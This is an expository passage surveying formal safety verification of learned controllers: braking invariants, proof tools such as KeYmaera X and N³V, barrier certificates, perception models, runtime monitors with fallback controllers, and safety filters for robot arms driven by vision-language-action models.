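Suppose a learned controller sets a car's acceleration every T seconds, anywhere from full braking at rate B to full acceleration at rate A. The car is moving at speed v, and a stationary obstacle is a distance d ahead. Braking at rate B from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2B), so a natural candidate for the invariant is the set of states from which the car can still stop:

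h = d − v²/(2B) ≥ 0

During full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Any weaker braking, or any acceleration, makes h fall.

A command is therefore safe if the car can still stop after carrying it out for one control period. In the worst case the car accelerates at rate A for the whole period. It travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT, so the condition is

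d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

With v = 30 m/s, T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 6 m/s², the car covers 3.01 metres during the period and then needs 76.00 metres to stop, or about 79 metres in total. Replacing A with the acceleration the controller actually chooses gives the distance each command requires at this speed:

| Command | Distance required |
|---|---|
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 75.0 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 76.5 m |
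| Hold speed | 78.0 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 79.0 m |

The proof goes from one reading to the next. If the car can stop now and the command meets its requirement, the car can also stop at the next reading. Since h never rises during a period, it also stays at or above zero between the readings. Full braking always meets its requirement, so the controller always has a safe option. The argument holds for any number of periods, and so for a trip of any length.

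Like the condition on the dam's floodgate, this one applies to any controller, because the proof never looks inside it.

It also does not need exact values for the car. The required distance monotonically increases with v, T and A and decreases with B, so a distance that is safe at the upper limits of v, T and A and the lower limit of B is safe for all values within those limits. If an engineer knows only that the brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s² and the engine at most 2 m/s², 79 metres is enough for every such car.

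### Checking that a network obeys the rule

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine a proof of this kind with a check of the network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of program α. In this notation, the car's safety is

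start → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. To prove it, an engineer supplies an invariant and uses a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to show that the invariant holds at the start, implies safety and survives one repetition. The "control" part is a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state.

An existing method, ModelPlex, derives from the envelope a formula for testing whether a command is permitted in a given state. Teuber and colleagues then require the network to satisfy

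state is in the invariant → the network's command passes the test

for every state. This statement is about a single decision and involves no motion, so a network verifier can check it. They prove that any network that satisfies it inherits the safety guarantee without a time limit.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the test contains conditions with squares and products, joined by "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote N³V, a tool that divides the inputs into regions, encloses the curves between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If that verifier finds a possible violation, N³V isolates a region around it in which the ReLU network is a single linear function. An exact solver then determines whether the violation is real. For one aircraft controller, separating every combination of conditions could have produced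 39 trillion cases, but N³V generated only about 19,000 problems.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

The table shows results for two of the three tasks that Teuber and colleagues studied.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 256 | unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 1.5 to 5 minutes |
| The same network, retrained | 256 | safe except at very short distances | 1 to 5 minutes |
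| Aircraft advice, two networks | 270 each | safe for the cases checked | 17 and 21 minutes |
| Aircraft advice, six networks | 270 each | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

N³V lists all the regions where a network breaks the rule, which helps with retraining. For the car, Teuber and colleagues started about 13% of the training runs in those regions. After two rounds, the only unsafe states left were in a small region at distances below 0.08, which an emergency brake would have to cover. They set the braking rate to 100, which in metres and seconds would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result demonstrates the method but is limited evidence about real cars.

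They also tried four tools from the 2022 reachability competition on the task, limited to 0.009% of the states. Only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds.

The aircraft networks come from VerticalCAS, which competition tools had proved safe only with the pilot's response fixed in advance. The envelope here covers every vertical speed the advice permits. Each network handles one previous piece of advice. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, but the other six can give advice that leads to an avoidable near miss. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The two proofs assume that the other aircraft is flying level, and they leave out "clear of conflict" messages. A partial search with a climbing or descending intruder also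 found failures in the two networks that had passed.

The third task was to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network had no crashes in 30,000 test steps, yet N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The failures occur only with particular sequences of gusts, which random wind rarely produces.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) extended the method to a highway where the car in front can also brake and accelerate. Their proof lets the controlled car's reaction time and braking strength vary within limits during the trip. They trained two networks, and both failed the check. The first had nearly 15,000 regions of unsafe behaviour. Simulations run from examples in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop.

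Prebet and colleagues trained the second network on far more emergency braking. It then drove from 1,000 random starts behind a braking car without a crash. The network has only 32 hidden neurons, but the check took 1.9 hours. It found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to thousands of simulated crashes.

In a few of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator advanced the motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. Almost all of the crashes that the network caused remained.

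### Training a second network as a certificate

Someone had to find the invariants in these examples by hand or in published work. Learning a certificate automates this search by training a second network to act as the barrier or Lyapunov function. A verifier then checks the inequalities, and any violation it finds becomes a new training example. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) notes that methods that rely on training alone often give no formal guarantee or are too conservative.

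Checking a barrier network is harder than bounding its output, because h' depends on the network's slope multiplied by the plant's rate of change. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) compute linear bounds for both factors and for their product. If the result is inconclusive, they split the region in two and check each half.

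The new method verified all six test networks on a desktop computer. The largest, with 512 hidden neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest took 36 minutes and about three million regions, although it had only 128 hidden neurons, the same number as the fastest. A general-purpose solver, dReal, needed 11 and 30 minutes for two networks that the new method verified in under six seconds each, and it ran out of time on two others.

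A control barrier function h requires only that some available command keeps h from falling too fast. Meeting this condition proves that a safe controller exists, but not that a particular learned controller is safe. To prove that, the verifier has to check the condition using the command the controller actually gives. It also has to allow for the control period, since the condition assumes that the command can change at every moment.

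Training can also include the verification. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the training error accounts for whole sets of states, so the barrier function is valid once training converges. The tested networks had ten or fewer neurons in their hidden layers.

Lyapunov functions are also hard to verify near the target. V' is zero at the target, so even very tight bounds can't show that it is negative at states arbitrarily close by. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) excludes a set of states from the check and tightens the bounds elsewhere by limiting how fast the network's slope can change. It describes verification as the main challenge in training these functions.

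The quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 network-verification competition tests a Lyapunov function for a system with six state variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, each problem covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Solving all 80 problems, as the winner did, therefore doesn't by itself prove the result for the whole region.

### Thousands of variables, if the system is monotone

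Much larger proofs are possible when raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) call this a qualitative property that an engineer can often infer from the physics without knowing the equations. Their method assumes this property and otherwise needs only a simulator.

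The method trains a certificate W that never decreases when a state variable increases, and aims to show that W stays at or below a limit δ. It divides the states into boxes and compares two corners of each. In the simplest version, if W is at most δ at the lowest corner, it must also be at most δ one step after the highest corner. If W is at most δ at any state in the box, it is also at most δ at the lowest corner, so the check applies. That state's successor lies below the highest corner's successor, so W is at most δ there too.

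| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Protein production in a cell | 500 | 8,001 | 62 minutes |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Two other methods verified the population model with two variables but failed with three. Neither method used the monotone structure, so the comparison mainly shows how much that one piece of qualitative knowledge helps.

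The method also requires that raising any variable of a bad state gives another bad state. Upper limits on traffic density or drug concentration meet this condition, but a requirement to keep a rod between two angles does not.

Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may lack the property to be proved. This happens with Moore's rotating square, where the bounds from the embedding grow without limit, and the controlled pendulum has the same pattern of influences. We can therefore infer little about balancing robots from results on systems with thousands of variables.

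### Replacing the physics with a simpler model

If the plant's equations are the obstacle, a neural abstraction replaces them with a network whose error has a proved limit. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a network N to imitate the plant's rate of change f. A solver then proves that the two differ by at most ε everywhere in the region of interest, or finds a state where they differ by more, which goes back into the training data. The abstract model is

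x' = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε

where d may vary in any way within its limit. Every motion of the original system within the region is also a motion of this model, so a safety proof for the model covers the original.

Suppose a tank drains at a rate of √x and fills at a rate of 0.75, in suitable units. Between the levels 0.25 and 1, the straight line 1/3 + 2x/3 differs from √x by at most 0.042. The abstract model is then

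x' = 0.75 − (1/3 + 2x/3) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.042

At a level of 0.25, x' is at least 0.208, and at a level of 1 it is at most −0.208. The water rises at the lower end and falls at the upper end, so the range is an invariant of the real tank too. The approximation does not change this conclusion because its error is smaller than the margin at each end.

A ReLU network gives a model made of linear pieces, and mature tools exist for such models. Abate and colleagues report results comparable with those of Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear equations. Their method also works where a rate of change has an infinite slope, as √x does when the tank is empty. Such slopes violate the assumptions of many tools.

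*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares this version with one in which each piece has a constant rate of change and another that uses smooth curves. Coarser models are easier to analyse, but their larger errors can make a proof impossible. In both papers, the safety checks follow sets of states only for a limited time. Proving safety without that limit requires an invariant of the abstract model, as in the tank example.

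### The cost of finding an invariant and of obeying it

For the car, the invariant came from an emergency manoeuvre. The car is safe as long as it can still brake to a halt, and a halted car stays safe. Many machines have no safe resting state. A gliding drone can't stop, and it may stay airborne for any length of time, depending on the air currents. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) set out to prove a property with no time limit, but no available tool could handle both that property and the drone's equations. The study replaced this goal with two simpler tasks, one with a time limit and one that left out the motion of the whole system.

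Even a good invariant may forbid behaviour that would nearly always be harmless. The braking condition treats the obstacle as stationary, so at 30 m/s it would keep a car 79 metres behind another car travelling at the same speed. Prebet and colleagues avoid this by comparing where the two cars would stop. If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 56 metres to stop, and the required gap falls to about 23 metres.

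Even modest uncertainty about the brakes cancels this gain. If the following car's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the gap rises to about 61 metres. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the controller would have to brake each time. Better knowledge of the brakes would allow a shorter gap without any change to the network.

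## Sensors, modelling errors and checks on the running machine

A car can be unsafe even though its safety proof is valid, if the proof assumes the wrong figure for the brakes. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops from 30 m/s in 75 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres. If the controller relies on the higher figure and starts braking 75 metres from an obstacle, the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it covers only cars that can brake at 6 m/s² or more, so it does not apply to this car on the wet road.

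The assumed control period can also be wrong. With the figures used earlier, a car at 30 m/s needs a gap of 79 metres before it may accelerate for one period of 0.1 seconds. If slow image processing stretches the period to 0.3 seconds, the car needs 87 metres.

Faster feedback is not always safer, either. The single pendulum's controller in the 2026 competition meets its requirement when the motor holds each command for a control period, but fails it with continuous feedback. Sasaki and colleagues give a run that starts at the upper corner of the permitted range, in which the rod does not get back inside one radian within half a second. The delay in held commands probably explains the difference, since it acts like a small extra push in the direction of motion and so brings a returning rod back slightly sooner. A proof for one timing therefore doesn't carry over to another, even one with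 faster feedback.

### Lidar

Most of the controllers described so far receive the state directly, for example as an angle and a speed. If a controller uses a lidar or a camera instead, the proof also needs a model of what the sensor returns in every state. This model can be harder to write than the equations of motion, because readings depend on surfaces, light and weather as well as on the machine.

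Lidar measures distance with laser beams, so geometry gives a natural model. Suppose a wall lies along the line x = c, and a beam leaves the robot at a fixed angle α from the perpendicular to the wall. The reading is then

(c − x) / cos α

which is a linear function of the robot's position x. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, divide a floor plan into regions in which each beam always hits the same wall, so that every reading is linear within a region. Eight beams and eight obstacle corners give 111 regions. With 298 beams and 12 corners there are 142,487, which their program found in under 90 seconds.

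A solver then combines these formulas with a ReLU network and the robot's motion to find which regions the robot can move between. Working backwards from the obstacles gives a set of starting states from which the robot never hits one, however long it runs. Analysing the network takes the most time. For three layers with 62 neurons in total, finding the possible on/off patterns in a single region took three and a half hours.

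The model assumes that the obstacles are known and have straight sides, that the robot never turns, and that every lidar beam returns the exact distance. It checks for collisions only at the end of each time step. Sun and colleagues tested the method in simulation and left lidar errors for later work.

If the robot can turn, α changes and the reading is no longer linear. For a robot 0.75 metres from a wall, a beam at 80° from the perpendicular reads 4.32 metres. Turning the robot by one degree changes the reading to 3.93 or 4.79 metres, depending on the direction, so a small uncertainty about the heading makes some readings very uncertain.

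Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, faced this problem with a small racing car like the one in the segment-by-segment proof. They wanted to prove that it could drive for seven seconds, through a right-angled turn, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. The car's lidar has 1,081 beams, but their tool could handle only about 40. They trained 12 controllers that use 21 beams and verified seven of them. The tool crashed or ran out of time on the other five, which does not show that those controllers are unsafe.

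They then tested each controller on a real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered, then ten times in the unmodified hallway. The table groups the results by verdict and training method. DDPG is the 2015 method mentioned earlier, and TD3 is a later refinement of it.

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
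|---|---|---|
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

With the shiny surfaces covered, about 90% of runs were safe whether or not the tool had verified the controller. In the unmodified hallway, safety depended far more on the training method than on whether the controller had been verified, and the two verified DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs. When a shiny surface deflects a beam, the lidar reports open space in that direction. In the geometric model, every beam in a new scan comes back from the nearest wall, so the proofs did not apply to these scans.

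Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five beams near the corner. Four controllers then completed between 24% and 83% of their runs safely, but no training method they tried produced a controller that coped with the missing beams. A later study of the same car, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflections as adversarial noise, meaning errors that may occur in the most harmful pattern. This makes the model more realistic but much larger. Five of 21 beams can go missing in 20,349 ways, and a proof has to cover all of them at every reading.

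### Cameras

No simple formula describes a camera image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading. Each image has 128 pixels, and most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a runway, so it is hard even to define the images that a proof should cover.

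They therefore trained a second network, called a generator, to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's state and two numbers that represent other variation in the images, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, whose output existing tools can bound.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They then used a monotonic relation to bound the motion. Sine increases over the relevant headings, so the largest heading in a cell gives the largest sideways movement. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, at most 10° off course, reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not rule out that an aircraft starting near the edge and pointing outward leaves the runway before reaching that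 region.

The result covers a new image only if the generator could have produced it. The study tested the generator by measuring how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. This test exposed a flaw in an alternative generator, which had learned to show only the gaps between the dashes. However, all the training images came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the test does not cover rain or dusk. The study also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, because extreme values produced distorted images. The proof therefore covers 64% of the combinations used in training the generator.

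*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the images were also reduced from colour at 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to greyscale at 8 by 16 pixels.

A generator's extra inputs usually have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof about them covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes this to a conflict between the aims of generators, which are designed to produce varied images, and those of verification, which needs a small set tied to definite conditions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address the conflict with an image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so an engineer can say which conditions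 the proof covers.

They tested their methods on a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle, dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Earlier work on this task had left 38% of the cells undecided.

| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | Image model | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | older generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
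| Colour | new model with physical inputs | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. To make the colour version manageable, they also replaced the attention-based network that estimates the distance to the obstacle. In ten GPU-hours, the tool verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the replacement's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the larger network.

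Akinwande and colleagues used only simulated images and have no proof relating their image model to a real camera. Small images are a common restriction in this kind of work. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also lists grey, low-resolution images among its limitations.

### Bounding the perception error

An engineer can bound the error in what a network infers from images instead of modelling the images themselves. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* for a simulated car that estimates its position and heading within a lane. They divided the car's states into cells, used data to find the network's typical bias in each, and calculated how far an estimate could stray from that typical value before the car's tracking error might grow. The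 safety requirement therefore determines the size of the bound, and the data determine only its centre. Finally, they counted how often the network's estimates fell within the bound.

With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates were within the bound in several cells. Near the middle of the lane, almost none were. A simplified car shows why. Suppose the car is y metres from the middle, estimates this distance with an error e, and corrects half of the estimated distance at each step. Its new distance is

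y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2

If the distance must never grow, the error e can be no larger in size than y, so no error is allowed in the exact middle. If the car only has to stay within one metre of the middle, any error up to one metre is acceptable everywhere in that band. The choice of invariant can therefore matter as much as the quality of the network.

This method assumes that new images cause errors like those in the sample, which covered three types of road and two lighting conditions. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of estimates within the bound as the probability that the car is safe. If each estimate had a 90% chance of being within the bound, 20 independent estimates in a row would all be within it only 12% of the time. An estimate outside the bound does not necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

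### Testing the model against data

An engineer can test a model against recorded runs. The engineer takes a reading from a log, finds every state that fits it within the sensor's known error, and computes all the states the model allows from those at the time of the next reading. If none of them fits that reading, either the model is wrong or the sensor is less accurate than assumed. No number of matches can prove that the model and the assumed sensor error are correct. The test should use runs that were not used to set the model's ranges.

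Small modelling errors may show up only over several readings. Suppose a car measures its speed every 0.1 seconds to within 0.1 m/s. The model assumes that full braking cuts speed by at least 0.6 m/s in each period, but the road allows only 0.4. The measured change between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, so a single period may not reveal the modelling error. Over three periods, the measured drop should be at least 1.6 m/s if the model is right, but on this road it can be at most 1.4.

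Widening the model's ranges makes it fit more of the data, but the guarantees proved from the model become weaker. Suppose an engineer records 300 emergency stops on the kinds of road where the car will drive. Braking reaches at least 6 m/s² in 270 of them, at least 5 in 294 and at least 4 in all 300. The table shows the effect of using each value as the model's minimum braking, based on the earlier braking condition with a control period of 0.1 seconds. The last column assumes that the car detects every obstacle at 100 metres.

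| Braking assumed, at least | Recorded stops that fit | Gap needed at 30 m/s | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 270 | 79 m | 33.8 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 294 | 94 m | 30.9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 300 | 117 m | 27.7 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 300 | 231 m | 19.6 m/s |

Assuming a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² fits all the data and lowers the top speed by 18% compared with assuming 6. If the stops are independent, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops on such roads fall below 4 m/s². The data don't apply to ice unless some of the stops were on ice. Assuming 2 m/s² would cover slipperier roads but limit the car to about 70 km/h.

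Sensor errors also lengthen the required gaps. If the car may overestimate the distance to an obstacle by up to two metres, every gap in the table has to be two metres longer. This calculation must use the largest error that can occur, not an average such as the 38 centimetres in the braking study.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor makes the same comparison while the machine is running. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, can produce a test of whether the machine's motion fits the physical model, as well as a test of whether a command is permitted. The method derives a formula relating two successive states, with a proof that the model allows any step that satisfies the formula. For a car under full braking, the formula would require the speed to fall by at least 6 m/s each second. If the test fails, the safety proof no longer applies and something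 else has to keep the car safe.

The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and the simple one takes over while it can still handle the machine's state.

The two-neuron controller could serve as the fallback for a pendulum. It keeps the rod within 30° of upright if the energy V starts below 0.131. Suppose a much larger network normally sets the motor's push, anywhere between −1 and 1. That push differs from the fallback's by at most 2, so V can rise no faster than twice the rod's speed. The speed is at most 0.51 radians per second in this region, so V can rise by at most 0.052 in a control period of 0.05 seconds. If the fallback takes over whenever V is measured at 0.079 or above, the rod stays within 30° whatever the large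 network does. This assumes that the readings are accurate and that the fallback responds almost continuously.

The drawback is a smaller working region. The large network keeps control only while the rod passes through upright at less than about 0.4 radians per second, although the fallback could handle 0.51. A longer control period would shrink the region further.

A system of this general kind has been in service on F-16 fighter aircraft since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose the chance to recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. It monitors human pilots rather than a neural network, but the takeover depends on an accurate position and an accurate map, not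 on who or what was flying.

A monitor can also detect a problem too late. On the road that allows only 4 m/s², gentle braking at 3 m/s² works normally, so the readings match the model until the car has to brake hard. The speed readings in the earlier example would then reveal the error within 0.3 seconds. But a car that began braking 75 metres from the obstacle would already be too close to stop in time, and a fallback controller couldn't brake any harder. To prevent the crash, the fallback's proof would have to assume 4 m/s² from the start, which again requires a 117-metre gap.

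Slower machines leave more time to react. In the water tank, the level should fall whenever it is above 750 litres. If a fault makes it rise from there by 100 litres a minute instead, the remaining 250 litres take two and a half minutes to fill, which may be long enough to close a valve.

A fallback that uses the same sensors as the learned controller can fail with it. If the racing car's lidar reads a reflective wall as open space, an emergency brake that relies on the same lidar won't engage. The pendulum has the same weakness. If its sensor understates leans to one side by 16°, the two-neuron controller pushes back less than gravity pulls at every such lean, and the rod falls. A separate sensor helps only if the same conditions don't disturb both. Fog, for instance, can affect both a camera and a lidar.

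### Certification guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, a non-binding concept paper covering applications that assist people. In 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on how mathematical proofs could support the approval of learned components.

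The report's case study is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. One property is that small changes in the input should change the estimate only slightly. Another, monotonicity, is that signs of greater wear should not increase the estimated life. Both properties concern only the network, so proving them would not show that the sensor measures wear correctly.

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to use monitors and fallback controllers, in an arrangement like simplex, to limit the behaviour of a complex aircraft function that engineers cannot fully verify.

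Developers also have to define the conditions in which a system may operate, known as its operational design domain. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that their maps of where a network's estimates stay within the safe bound could help. For the car whose proof assumes braking of 6 m/s², the domain would have to exclude every road where the car can't brake that hard. A person or another system would then have to recognise such a road before the car drove onto it at full speed.

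## Applying the method to robots and software agents run by large models

Vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, are far too large for current tools to bound their output tightly. An engineer can avoid the problem by assuming that the model might issue any command. The proof is then about a filter, a much smaller program that checks each command before it reaches the motors. The car's braking condition worked the same way, since it held for any controller whose commands passed the test.

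The approach also applies to software agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or making payments. For a software agent, the limit is on money or access instead of distance, and the proof relies on rules that other programs enforce instead of on physics.

### A filter between the model and the motors

Most recent robot filters use a barrier function h. Suppose h is the gap between a robot's gripper and a glass. The filter requires

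h' ≥ −αh

and passes on whichever permitted command is closest to the one the model chose. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, set α to 10 per second. At a gap of 10 centimetres, the gripper may then approach the glass at up to 1 metre per second, and at 1 centimetre, at up to 0.1 metres per second.

The robot receives a new command every 0.05 seconds. If it approaches at the speed limit for that long, it covers half of the remaining gap, so it gets closer and closer without touching the glass. If each command lasted longer than 0.1 seconds, the same rule would allow a collision.

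The filter also needs the glass's position. In Hu and colleagues' system, a vision-language model uses the instruction to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements give its shape. The system then encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle, provided the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose both shapes.

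The filter was tested on π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles on or near the robot's path. It raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. The robot also completed 67.5% of its tasks, up from 57.8%, partly because it no longer knocked obstacles into its own way.

The theorem guarantees no collisions, so in the remaining 31% of episodes at least one of its assumptions failed or something outside its scope hit the obstacle. Hu and colleagues report that the system sometimes named the wrong object or underestimated the obstacle's size, and that an unguarded part of the arm sometimes hit it.

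### Guarding the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and solves Poisson's equation on it,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

with f negative everywhere and h equal to zero on the surface of every obstacle. The solution is positive in all the free space between obstacles, so it can serve as a barrier function for a scene of any shape. In one dimension, with f = −2 and walls at 650 and 750, the solution is (x − 650)(750 − x), the same barrier function that worked for the water tank.

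The filter checks the condition at several hundred points on the arm and the held object. To cover the surface between these points, it enlarges every obstacle by the distance between neighbouring points. With 1-centimetre cells throughout the workspace, updating the map took 262 milliseconds, long enough for a hand moving at 1 metre per second to travel 26 centimetres. Wilkinson and colleagues cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds by using 1-centimetre cells only near the task and 3-centimetre cells in most other places.

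Wilkinson and colleagues raised the share of episodes without a collision on Hu and colleagues' benchmark from 23.1% to 91.2%. The earlier filter reached 73.0% under the same rules for counting collisions. When they left out the points on the held object, their result fell to 76.7%, so much of the gain came from protecting what the robot carried.

The remaining collisions occurred because some obstacles never appeared in the cameras' view and some held objects slipped in the gripper. The simulator also registered contacts with invisible collision shapes larger than the objects, which could throw the arm off course. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, which completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way.

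Moving obstacles weaken the guarantee. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks the hazard with a camera. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

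Agarwal and Raghunathan state clearly which of the theorem's assumptions the running system breaks. The theorem requires a stationary hazard, exact measurements and commands that can change at every moment. In the tests, the hazard moved at 50 millimetres per second and the system updated its estimate of the hazard's position every 0.25 seconds, so the estimate could be off by 12.5 millimetres even with perfect tracking. When no command satisfies the condition, the system executes the model's original command. They therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

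### Stopping instead of steering

The car's proof worked because full braking was always available. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a robot arm near people. Its filter turns the model's next few commands into a planned path. At each step, up to a thousand times a second, it computes the space the arm could occupy if it continued briefly and then stopped along that path. It also computes everywhere the person could reach in that time. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm continues; otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

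The space needed between the robot and a person depends on how quickly the robot can stop. A joint turning at 2 radians per second, with the acceleration and jerk limits that Römer and colleagues used, needs about 0.225 seconds to stop. A person's hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in that time. The proof assumes a maximum speed for the person and limits on the errors in measuring the person's position and in following the planned path, but it doesn't assume which way the person will move.

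Some tasks require contact, so the filter can limit the energy of a collision instead of preventing it. Römer and colleagues set the limit at 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away. If the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 4 kilograms, it can move at about 0.36 metres per second. With the same mass, the limit of 0.014 joules for a clamped hand allows about 0.08 metres per second, and the limit of 0.001 joules for a fork near the eye allows about 0.02 metres per second.

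In tests of the filter, a real arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and fed a printed face. One of the controllers was a small vision-language-action model. The arm violated the safety conditions 56% of the time without the filter and never with it. Task success was about 80% in both cases.

Steering the arm away can reduce task completion more than stopping it. On the sorting task, the controller completed 43% of runs with a barrier-function filter, compared with 80% with the stopping filter. The barrier-function filter pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the training data, and the controller often failed to recover. However, an arm that stops in front of a vase will stay there until someone moves it.

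| Filter | What it protects | Test | Runs without a violation, unfiltered | Runs without a violation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | one obstacle, from the gripper | simulation | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | all mapped obstacles, from the arm and held object | simulation | 23.1% | 91.2% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | one moving obstacle, from the gripper, wrist and forearm | simulation | 34.4% | 72.7% |
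| Römer and colleagues | a person, from the arm | real arm | 0% | 100% |

The last row uses a stricter definition of a violation than the others, since coming too close to a person counts even without contact. It also comes from a setup where the system could measure the person's position well. The percentages therefore aren't a valid ranking of the four methods.

Training can also make dangerous commands rarer. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that extra training with safety labels raised π0.5's safety rate on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. Such training may reduce how often a filter has to intervene, but it doesn't limit what the model can command.

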